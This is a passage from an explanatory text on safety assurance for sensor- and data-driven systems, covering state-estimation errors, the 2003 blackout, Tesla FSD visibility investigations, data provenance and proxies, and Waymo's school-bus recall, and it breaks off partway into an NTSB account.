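where x is the state that they want to know, z is the list of readings, and e is the list of errors in those readings. H is a table of numbers that links the state to the readings, in this case by showing which flows each meter responds to.

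Let the two pipes carry 10 and 20 litres a second, and the third 30. With a meter on each pipe, the equation becomes three lines:

z₁ = x₁ + e₁

z₂ = x₂ + e₂

z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + e₃

The company has three meter readings for two unknown flows. Two meters would be enough to work out the flows, but the company needs the third to check the readings for errors.

Now the first meter develops a fault and reads 13, while the others correctly read 20 and 30. No pair of flows fits all three readings. The method of least squares chooses the pair that makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible:

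(13 − x₁)² + (20 − x₂)² + (30 − x₁ − x₂)²

Setting the derivative for each flow to zero gives 2x₁ + x₂ = 43 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 50. The solution is x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 19. The differences left over between the readings and this estimate are the residuals:

- first meter: 13 − 12 = 1
- second meter: 20 − 19 = 1
- meter on the joint flow: 30 − 31 = −1

Because the residuals are not zero, the company knows that something is wrong. But they are all the same size, so it cannot tell which meter to repair. Each of these explanations would produce exactly the same readings:

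| Faulty meter | Its error | True flows |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reads 3 too high | 10 and 20 |
| Second | Reads 3 too high | 13 and 17 |
| Joint flow | Reads 3 too low | 13 and 20 |

The estimate of 12 and 19 is wrong under all of them. A second meter on the first pipe would help the company identify the fault, provided that only one meter has gone wrong. If the new meter reads 10, the remaining three meters agree perfectly only when the faulty one is left out.

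A shared fault is worse. Suppose it adds 3 to both the first meter and the meter on the joint flow, so that the readings are 13, 20 and 33. Flows of 13 and 20 fit these readings exactly, so every residual is zero and the calculation does not reveal that the estimate for the first pipe is 30% too high.

This is a common-cause error, which affects several sensors or components at once because they share a source. For example, if a program calculates the joint flow by adding the other two readings, the company has only two measurements, although it appears to have three. Any error in the first meter then passes into the total.

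More generally, each residual in this example is ±(e₁ + e₂ − e₃)/3. Zero residuals mean only that the readings agree with one another, so any errors for which e₁ + e₂ − e₃ = 0 will go unnoticed. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows H for a power grid, and can alter enough of its readings, can construct such errors.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Grid operators use a much larger version of this calculation, in a program called a state estimator. They cannot measure everything, so the program combines many readings into one estimate of the grid's state. A second program then tests whether the grid could withstand the loss of another line. The estimator needs an accurate list of the lines in service, because that list determines H. If the list is wrong, the residuals will be large even if the meters are perfect.

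On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the afternoon's events in its final report (2004). The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator, oversaw the grid for several utilities, including FirstEnergy in northern Ohio. None of the software involved was a learned model.

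Shortly after noon a line in Indiana went out of service. MISO's estimator did not receive that line's status automatically, and from 12:15 its results no longer matched the readings. An analyst found the cause and corrected it by hand. But he had switched off the function that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on.

Colleagues noticed the problem at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had gone out of service at 14:02. A neighbouring coordinator monitored that line, and MISO's program had no automatic link to its status either, so staff had to telephone to find out. The estimator was running normally again by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the region.

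The residuals showed within minutes that something was wrong but, like the three meters, did not show what it was. Meanwhile, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 after touching trees, and MISO had no working tool to predict the effects of the next failure.

FirstEnergy's own control room had a different blind spot. Its alarm software had stopped at 14:14, but the operators did not realise this for more than an hour, because the silent alarm panel looked the same to them as it would have if the grid were healthy.

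MISO's missing data did not cause the blackout alone. The two lines it lacked data for were not the ones whose loss overloaded northern Ohio, and the task force also blamed FirstEnergy for neglecting its trees and not understanding the weaknesses of its own grid. With a working estimator, the people in charge would have had a warning, but they would still have had to act on it. However, other organisations had the missing information all afternoon. A table of states and measurements, with a row for each line, would have shown that MISO had no measurement for Stuart-Atlanta.

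### Harm without a fault

A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that causes harm even though every part works and meets its specification. For example, a repair shop would find nothing wrong with a camera that sees poorly in fog. FirstEnergy's alarm software, by contrast, had failed, and a technician could restart it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of cars, meaning hazards that remain when the electronics work as intended. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 26262, for hazards from malfunctioning electronics. The hazards in ISO 21448 may come from an insufficient specification, as when engineers never decided what a car should do in a dust cloud, or from insufficient performance, as when the camera cannot register a car 100 metres away in dust. Either insufficiency can stay harmless for years until the car meets a triggering condition,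 such as the dust.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the design or restricting where and when the system operates. They have to search for unknown ones through analysis, tests and driving on real roads, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument is the hardest to check because nobody can count the scenarios that no one has thought of. Engineers can start their search with the table of states, since any state that people only infer could change without their knowledge.

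### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. It uses only cameras to detect what lies ahead. In mid-2021, when Tesla began phasing out radar, it added software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is now investigating whether that software works.

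A warning can come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, and the brakes then reduce the speed by 6 metres a second every second, the car travels 150 metres before it stops. If fog cuts the cameras' range to 80 metres, an alert triggered only when they detect a stationary car comes 70 metres too late. The system has to detect the fog itself and either warn the driver or slow to about 70 km/h before an obstacle comes into view.

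NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency upgraded the inquiry on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

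Tesla began work on an update to the detection software the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has claimed that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare.

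NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, is close to a ready-made checklist for the limits of a sensor. Some of its questions correspond to the checks described above:

| Check | What the regulator asked Tesla |
|---|---|
| Range | How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare? |
| Blind areas | Which conditions of reduced visibility can it not recognise? |
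| Accuracy | How well does it measure relative speed in each of those conditions? |
| Delay | How long does it take to recognise the condition, alert the driver and disengage? |
| Errors | How many degraded scenes does its software miss, and how many clear ones does it flag? |

If Tesla has no test data for a condition, it has to describe how it expects performance to differ from the ideal and give the basis for that expectation. The regulator also asked for raw video, annotated video and pictures of the planned path. With these, it could work out whether the cameras, the model or the planning software had lost track of the vehicle ahead.

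In the letter, NHTSA also demands the background to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the document to the decision to remove radar, but its contents are not public. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for eight answers, including the one on this document, from 12 August to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still listed the case as an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that this stage often comes just before a recall, but the regulator has not concluded that there is a defect.

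Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not establish how dangerous the system is in fog, since nobody has published how far the cars drove in fog or how often attentive drivers crash in it without FSD. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, so even the manufacturer may not know the true number. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla also sought confidential treatment for one entire response, which therefore has no public version.

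### What another sensor adds

Jalopnik argues that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or lidar, and asks why a carmaker would not use them. This is fair for radar, but fog and dust also scatter lidar's laser light. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued against radar when the company switched it off: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". He was claiming that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, making the combined picture worse.

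Whether he was right depends on how the software combines the two sensors. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre and radar with one of 3 metres, and their errors are independent. The software can average the two readings equally, or it can weight each according to its accuracy, which in clear weather means 90% for the camera and 10% for the radar. In fog the camera's error grows to 20 metres.

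| Conditions and weights | Typical error of the combined distance |
|---|---|
| Clear, equal weights | 1.6 m |
| Clear, weights that match the errors | 0.95 m |
| Fog, clear-weather weights | 18 m |
| Fog, weights that match the errors | 3.0 m |

A crude average of the camera and radar distances is worse than the camera's estimate alone, so radar may well have harmed a system that combined the two badly. With the right weights, radar improves the estimate slightly in clear weather and enormously in fog, but the software has to detect the fog before it can change the weights. Adding radar therefore doesn't remove the need to detect degraded cameras, though it helps by providing a second distance to compare with the camera's. When the two differ by 20 metres, one of the sensors must be wrong.

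It is difficult to detect that sensors have degraded by using those same sensors. The National Academies point out that software for checking whether a system is within its operating conditions will make its own mistakes if it relies on a learned model. Electrek describes a case in which the software behind a Tesla car-park feature failed to detect a blocked camera, and the car hit parked vehicles. Tesla later released updates so that the software would miss fewer blockages caused by snow or condensation.

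How much additional sensors help depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If three sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same obstacle only once in a billion. But if one obstacle in 10,000 appears in a dust cloud that blinds all three, they will together miss at least one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as many. A fourth sensor of the same kind would miss those obstacles too. Sensors can also fail together because they share a clock, a power supply or a mounting bracket, or rely on models trained on the same data.

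People and machines can also share a source of error. The driver is the backup when FSD's cameras fail, but low sun can dazzle both. According to Digital Trends, Tesla monitors the driver's attention mainly with a cabin camera, and the owner's manual states that this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun is a good reason to wear sunglasses, so the same glare could weaken the car's view of the road, the driver's view of the road and the car's view of the driver. Nothing published so far shows that this combination caused any of the nine crashes, but an analyst who listed the three separately would probably count them as three independent safeguards.

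More sensors also mean more false alarms, unless the system acts only when the sensors agree. Suppose two independent sensors each miss one obstacle in 100 and each raise one false alarm per 1,000 km. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only one in 10,000, but brakes unnecessarily twice every 1,000 km. A car that brakes only when both report one has almost no false alarms, but misses about two obstacles in 100. The designer has to choose which of these errors to accept when the sensors disagree.

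Before the Tempe accident, Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Tesla's experience suggests that false alarms can be annoying without being very dangerous. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas. Owners who complained typically said the car had lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on an empty road. The regulator counted about 25,900 affected vehicles but identified no collisions.

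The phantom-braking file also gives Musk's argument little support. Some of the complaints about Teslas came after the company switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which would be unexpected if radar had been the main source of noise. The link between the switch and the complaints is weak, because owners also filed more complaints when recalls and news stories drew attention to the problem. In early 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking, and NHTSA received only 45 reports in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026.

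A system can produce fewer false alarms by detecting hazards more accurately or by requiring more evidence before it reacts. The second method would also make it miss more real dangers. The letter of July 2026 asks Tesla about this trade-off for every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. It also asks why Tesla changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. There may be good reasons for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a less noticeable warning is easier to miss.

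The National Academies suggest that if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until it can. This response doesn't depend on a perfect sensor or a perfect alarm. Slowing gently delays the passengers a little, but it is much easier on the driver behind than a sudden stop.

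## Tracing the data and stating what it covers

A camera at the level crossing would show the town's engineers whether cars are standing on the rails, but not what data went into the purchased speed figure they use to time their green lights. Robotaxis also depend on outside data. Besides their own sensors, they may use maps drawn last year and models trained on drives in other cities. An operator therefore has to find out where each dataset came from and determine its scope, including which situations it leaves out.

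### A record for every body of data

A provenance record is a written account of where data came from, what happened to it on the way and who uses it. An operator can draw one up in four steps:

1. List the training data, the configuration data (such as maps and thresholds), the live inputs, the logs, and the outputs that other people reuse.
2. For each item, record its source, owner, purpose, period, exclusions, transformations and users.
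3. State which situations the item represents and which it does not.
4. Mark the entries that nobody could fill in, and name a person who will look for the answers.

For the town's speed figure, the second step might produce this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Movements of drivers' phones |
| Owner | The phone-data company, though the phone maker's settings decide which phones report |
| Purpose | Estimating journey times for drivers |
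| Period | The last few minutes if enough phones report, otherwise an average of earlier evenings |
| Exclusions | Cars with no reporting phone |
| Transformations | Averaging along the road, filling gaps |
| Users | The town's controller; others unknown |

The engineer would have to read the contract and call the company to complete this table. The "Purpose" entry matters because an error that delays a driver by three minutes may be acceptable in a journey planner but dangerous beside a railway.

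This kind of reuse is common. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in the car industry and other safety-critical work, between April and June 2026. One practitioner said the data "was not created for how we use it".

Configuration data and logs are easy to leave off the list. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, gives an example of the notes such data needs. One input was logged wrongly from 14 to 17 September, another did not exist before 7 October, and a third needs different code for data from before and after 1 November because the log format changed. Anyone who trains a model on that autumn's data without these notes will also train it on the logging error.

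The fourth step needs a person with some authority. In the organisations that Gopinath and colleagues studied, teams owned individual sources, models or checks, but nobody's role covered the chain that connected them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

### What the data leaves out

The product owner of a service that analyses vehicle fleets described a gap in its crash data to Gopinath and colleagues. The most violent impacts destroy the recording hardware in the vehicle, so those crashes never reach the database. The team can therefore study 10,000 crashes and wrongly believe that it understands crashes. The product owner estimated that the missing crashes are 10% of the total and include 95% of the fatal accidents. If so, about 1,100 crashes are missing and the database contains only one in 20 of the fatal accidents. Another 10,000 crashes from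 the same recorders would have the same gap.

A statement of scope should list situations as well as quantities. A reader who sees only "two million kilometres of driving" cannot know whether any of it was in snow. With six kinds of weather, four levels of light, 20 road layouts and 25 kinds of event, there are 12,000 combinations, so a log of 10,000 events must miss at least 2,000 of them. Nobody can collect data on every combination, so analysts have to start from the hazards and ask which combinations could lead to one.

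The reason a situation is missing from the data is worth recording because it often suggests the remedy. Engineers can simulate a city-wide power cut that has not happened yet, and police reports may describe what a recorder missed because it could not survive a crash. Sometimes engineers have removed the difficult cases themselves. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes models for detecting eye disease that developers had trained on clean images. Small specks of dust on the images were enough to make the models fail in use.

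Synthetic data can fill some of these gaps. One practitioner warned Gopinath and colleagues that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them, which enlarges the dataset without covering the boundary cases. Another used synthetic scenarios to cover rare events, and a third trusted synthetic depth measurements more than outdoor ones. These views are compatible, because an engineer can write a scenario to fill a gap she knows about, while a program that varies existing examples will mostly produce similar ones.

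### When the data measures something else

Data can also cover the right people and still measure the wrong thing. A proxy is a quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. The town's speed figure is a proxy for the space beyond the rails. The best-documented case of a misleading proxy is the American health care model that used the cost of past care to estimate a patient's needs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would raise the proportion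 of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The averages for the whole sample show how this came about:

| | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | 58% more |
| Annual cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | 12% more |

A model that predicts cost correctly will give the two groups nearly the same scores, although one is much sicker. The test that exposed the problem used a separate measure of health to compare patients with equal scores. That measure is also imperfect, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap in health is wider.

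Kroll and colleagues point out that the model's developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy concealed it. A provenance record might have helped them by stating that cost data is collected for billing and excludes all the care that patients needed but did not receive.

Researchers outside a company can rarely run such a test. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, its outputs and data on the patients' later health, which they describe as a rare opportunity because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. Their article did not name the algorithm or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. A hospital could not tell from the article alone whether it was using the same product.

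### How a correct record becomes wrong

Even if an engineer fills in every field correctly, the record may no longer describe the system a year later. Sculley and colleagues gave the classic account of how this happens.

One cause is entanglement. A learned model combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight the others deserve. The Google engineers call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even correcting an error in the data can do harm. Suppose the phone-data company's speeds had always been 5 km/h too low, and an algorithm had learned the town's table from past traffic. The algorithm would have set the lowest threshold at 10 km/h instead of 15. If the company then corrects its error without telling anyone, traffic moving at 12 km/h gets 24 seconds of green instead of 10, and twelve cars enter in each cycle instead of five.

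The town could keep using an old version of the figure until it has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend this but note that old versions become outdated and cost money to maintain. This works better for a map or a dictionary than for a live speed, which is useless an hour later. For live data, the town can at most ask the company to run the old and new calculations side by side for a while.

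Outputs can also acquire undeclared users, which are people or programs that rely on them without the owner's knowledge. Suppose the ambulance service's route planner reads the town's log of green times and treats a short green as a sign of a jam. The town then installs a detector that turns the lights red when a queue nears the rails, but the log still lists the planned green time. The planner reads 40 seconds in the log, detects no jam and sends an ambulance into the queue. The town's engineers tested the detector carefully, but they could not test its effect on the planner because they did not know it used the log.

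Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to outputs or agreeing formal terms of service with each user. If every user needs a separate key, the list of keys can serve as an initial list of users, though it will miss anyone who gets the data second-hand.

A system's own actions can change its data too. The town's controller never gives 40 seconds of green when the speed figure is below 15 km/h, so its logs cannot show what would happen if it did. A new model trained on those logs would learn only from situations the old one allowed. Developers can avoid this by setting aside some data that the model does not influence, or by sometimes choosing actions at random, though few towns would want random green times beside a railway.

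Feedback is harder to notice when it passes through another organisation. If a navigation app uses the same speed figure as the town's controller, a false reading of 38 km/h makes both systems treat the road as clear. The app sends more drivers there, and the controller lets more of them through. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms whose prediction models affect each other's trades. Neither firm could find the loop by examining its own model.

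An operator who uses a supplied model may not know what data the supplier trained it on, or may lose track when the supplier replaces the model. She can still enter the supplier's name, the version and the date in the record, write "unknown" under training data, and test the model on situations from her own system. Those tests can reveal particular weaknesses, but they do not replace knowledge of the training data. For instance, good results would mean very little if the supplier had trained the model on the same examples.

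The 2015 account describes these mechanisms but does not measure how often they occur, and it comes from engineers at a single company. Interviews with practitioners elsewhere give a better idea of how common such problems are.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which a data problem causes growing harm at later stages. Between May and July 2020 they interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care, farming and road safety. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. About 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project.

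| Cause of the cascade | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Contact with a changeable physical world | 54.7% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% |
| Conflicting rewards for the people involved | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

Cascades from the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years. In an Indian road-safety project, the slightest camera movement caused the system to miss traffic violations. An American clean-energy team trained its model on satellite images of the north-eastern United States but could not apply it to its target region, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. In both cases, the training data did not cover the camera angle or region in which people later used the model.

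In a conservation project in India, a model predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers disputed the locations. The developers then learned that their data did not include most of the poaching attacks. If the patrollers had followed the model, they might have concentrated on some areas and left others open to poachers. The patrollers noticed the error because they knew the forest, which is a good reason to ask such people to read the statement of scope before anyone trains a model.

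The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, whom the researchers found partly through personal contacts and referrals, so it does not estimate how many AI projects fail in this way. Many of the teams had little money and had to collect their data from scratch, but six years later Gopinath and colleagues found similar problems in companies with mature development processes. Their sample was smaller and they did not count how often the problems occurred, but their findings suggest that money alone does not solve the problem.

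The newer interviews also describe a problem that the older study barely discussed. Engineers now use models to check data when there is too much for people to inspect. One team runs its trained model over all its labelled recordings and sends those with unusually large errors back for relabelling. This finds mistakes, but the model learned from labels of the same kind, so the data and the model checking it can share a common-cause error. If the labellers consistently misplaced a certain type of lane marking, for example, the model may have learned the same mistake and so fail to flag it.

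*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that harm usually appears in a different place from where the control belongs. Its evidence is a table of incidents, each of which crossed from one area of governance to another. Because the table collects failures that spread, it cannot show how often failures do so. Still, the camera and the satellite images fit the argument, because in both cases the failure appeared in the model's predictions but had to be fixed in how the data was collected.

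### Unapproved AI in water, energy and communications

Some data leaves the provenance record because employees take it elsewhere. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) studied the use of generative AI in critical infrastructure without an employer's approval. They interviewed 32 people, mostly executives and managers, at 27 Australian organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in water and sewerage services, ten in energy and seven in communications.

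Only one organisation reported no unapproved use, which it attributed to blocking the tools early. Elsewhere, staff used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations and write code, and one participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people did this. Employees had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. One organisation's software for detecting data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Participants knew of no serious harm, and none reported unapproved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

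Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues define an assurance boundary, which encloses the systems, processes and controls that keep an organisation's data flows and decisions observable and open to audit. It can differ from the system boundary. For example, a pumping station may lie inside a water company's system boundary. If an engineer pastes the station's drawings into a public chatbot and copies the answer into a maintenance manual, part of the manual's history now lies outside the assurance boundary, and the next reader cannot find out where the advice came from.

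Data and decisions can cross this boundary in three ways. Employees may use public tools, as the engineer did. Technically skilled staff may install their own models. Third, the vendor of software the organisation has already approved may switch on a new AI feature, or employees may use that software in ways nobody has assessed. One participant complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want". An inventory that lists only approved products would miss all three, the third because the product's name stays the same.

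The evidence for widespread use is fairly good, since some organisations had logs to support it. The negative findings are weaker because managers were describing behaviour that employees may hide from them, and the organisation that blocked chatbots could not necessarily see what its staff did on their own phones. Several participants preferred monitoring to blocking because a ban may push use to where the employer cannot observe it. The study found chatbots in office work, not in the control of pumps or power lines, so any effect on those services would probably be indirect, through a manual, a calculation or a piece of code.

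### Estimating how often something new will happen

A statement of scope cannot list situations that nobody has encountered, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how often they will occur. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose a robotaxi company has a sample of 10,000 unusual events from its cars, sorted into types such as "dark traffic light" or "animal on the road". Fifty of the types appear exactly once. Now take one event out of the sample and ask whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 50 of the events it does not, because each was the only one of its type. The share of events that would have been new, given all the others, is therefore 50 in 10,000. The Good–Turing estimate uses this share for the next event:

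chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N = 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

Here n₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of events. If the fleet has 20,000 such events a day, about 100 of them will be of types missing from the sample. Several of these 100 events may share a type, and the daily count will fall as the company adds new types to its list.

The result depends heavily on how analysts define a type. These invented figures all describe the same 10,000 events:

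| What counts as a type | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type | New-type events a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five broad headings | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Kind of event | 50 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Kind of event, weather and time of day | 600 | 6% | 1,200 |
| Exact place and second | 10,000 | 100% | 20,000 |

A company could get a reassuring number by defining event types broadly. It would be more honest to put two events in the same type only if the system should respond to both in the same way. Whether an event counts as new also depends on whether the log tracks individual cars or the whole fleet. In a log kept car by car, the San Francisco power cut would appear as thousands of dark traffic lights, a type the company already knew. It would be new only in a log of events that affect the whole fleet.

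The estimate also assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones and that the events are independent. If 30 cars report the same street parade, a rare type of event appears 30 times and is not counted among the types seen once, which makes the estimate too low. The count also misses events that destroy the device recording them.

The first assumption no longer holds when the company moves to a new city. If the 0.5% figure came from a city without trams or snow, for example, it would not apply to a city that has both, and the company would need to start again with local data. If it drove there with safety drivers, recorded 1,000 events and found 30 whose types were not on the old list, the share would be 3%, or 600 a day at the same volume. Both figures measure how often new types of event occur. A safety case also needs a separate argument about how often the system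 fails.

### How much to record

Investigators need detailed logs after an accident, and auditors need access to data before one. Recording everything would be the simplest way to fill all these gaps, but it could produce an enormous amount of data. Suppose each of 800 robotaxis produces one gigabyte of raw sensor data a second and drives for 16 hours a day. The fleet would generate about 46 million gigabytes a day. If it had 20,000 unusual events a day, keeping only the 30 seconds around each one would take 600,000 gigabytes, or 1.3% of the total.

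Recording only the moments that the software classifies as unusual saves storage, but it can miss the software's own errors. If a car drives past a fallen cyclist without detecting her, nothing triggers a recording. The company can reduce this problem by also keeping clips from randomly chosen moments and having people watch them. Two thousand such clips a day would increase storage by only a tenth, though they could still miss a very rare failure.

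Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. The cars' cameras film people who never agreed to it, and European law gives people a right to have their data deleted in some circumstances. A practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that deleting a person's record does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. This is a reason to collect less personal data, but not to keep a less detailed provenance record. A company has to know which models it trained on a person's data before it can try to remove that influence. The provenance record needs few personal details, since it can state the data's source, period and exclusions without including anyone's face or route.

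Suppliers may refuse to answer questions that involve trade secrets, but the operator can sometimes manage with less information than she first asked for. The town only needs to know whether the current speed figure comes from tonight's phones or from earlier evenings. The phone-data company could send that as a yes or no with each reading, without revealing its algorithm. The controller could then give 10 seconds of green whenever the figure came from earlier evenings. This would slow the evening traffic, but even with the county's shorter green, more cars could leave the road in each cycle than entered it.

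## Keeping the description accurate as the system changes

The town's engineers can now describe their road fairly well. But the rest of their description, like the provenance record, can become wrong even if no one in the town hall makes a mistake.

The most obvious cause is a new version of a model, which may behave differently in situations where its developers did not mean to change its behaviour. A company may also take its system to a city with different roads, weather and habits. Suppliers alter their services, as the phone maker did with its privacy setting. Experienced staff leave, and their replacements may have less training. People also adapt to the system. If the town installs a queue detector at the crossing, the engineers will have tested it on drivers who were new to it, but some drivers will learn when it turns the lights red and speed up to beat the change.

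### An owner, a sign and a trigger

An operator can keep a description up to date in four steps:

1. List the assumptions in the boundary record, the table of states and the provenance record.
2. Give each assumption an owner, an observable sign that it still holds, and a trigger for reviewing it.
3. Compare internal records with evidence from outside the organisation.
4. Decide in advance what will restrict or stop the operation.

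School buses make a good example for a robotaxi company. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*, all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The arm is a folding sign on the side of the bus. The second step might produce these entries:

| Assumption | Owner | Observable sign | Review trigger |
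|---|---|---|---|
| Cars wait while the stop arm is out | Head of driving software | Passings per 1,000 stopped buses | Any new software release, or one passing on video |
| Remote assistants recognise active bus signals | Head of remote assistance | Wrong answers in a weekly sample | New staff, new training or a reworded question |
| The company learns of every passing | Incident manager | Passings that only the school district recorded | One such passing |
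| Bus routes and hours are up to date | City manager | The district's timetable | A new school year or a new city |

Each recorded assumption should have an owner, a named person with the authority to start a review. An assumption such as "assistants are attentive" should be reworded so that someone could observe if it were false. The recorded assumptions can later support a safety case.

Some triggers are events, such as a software release, while others are levels that a measurement has to reach. A lower level detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a fleet's cars creep forward at a stopped school bus once a week on average, and these events are independent. If three in one week trigger a review, chance alone will cause about four reviews a year. Raising the trigger to five would reduce that to about one every five years. But if the true average doubled to two a week,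 the company would need about 19 weeks to notice with the higher trigger, compared with three weeks with the lower one. The lower trigger makes sense if a false alarm takes an engineer an afternoon, but it would be harder to justify if each alarm suspended the service.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release dated 20 August. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way, and the car drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm.

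The older feature was harmless until a change elsewhere in the software affected it. Sculley and colleagues described this kind of entanglement at Google. A review trigger that covered only changes to the school-bus rules would have missed this change. Repeating the school-bus tests for every release would be safer.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus with its stop arm out. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. A committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the company finished installing it on 17 November. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

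People outside the company had also noticed the problem. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed one of the cars driving around a school bus in September. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month, reasoning that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

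The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 incidents since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars passed school buses, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The district complained that five of the 19 passings came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the software until 17 November, so some of the cars may not have had it yet, which makes these five weaker evidence against the fix. A passing on 1 December is harder to explain this way. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the district had shown Waymo a video of it (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

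### The assistant's answer on 12 January

The best-documented passing took place eight weeks after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs it partly from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

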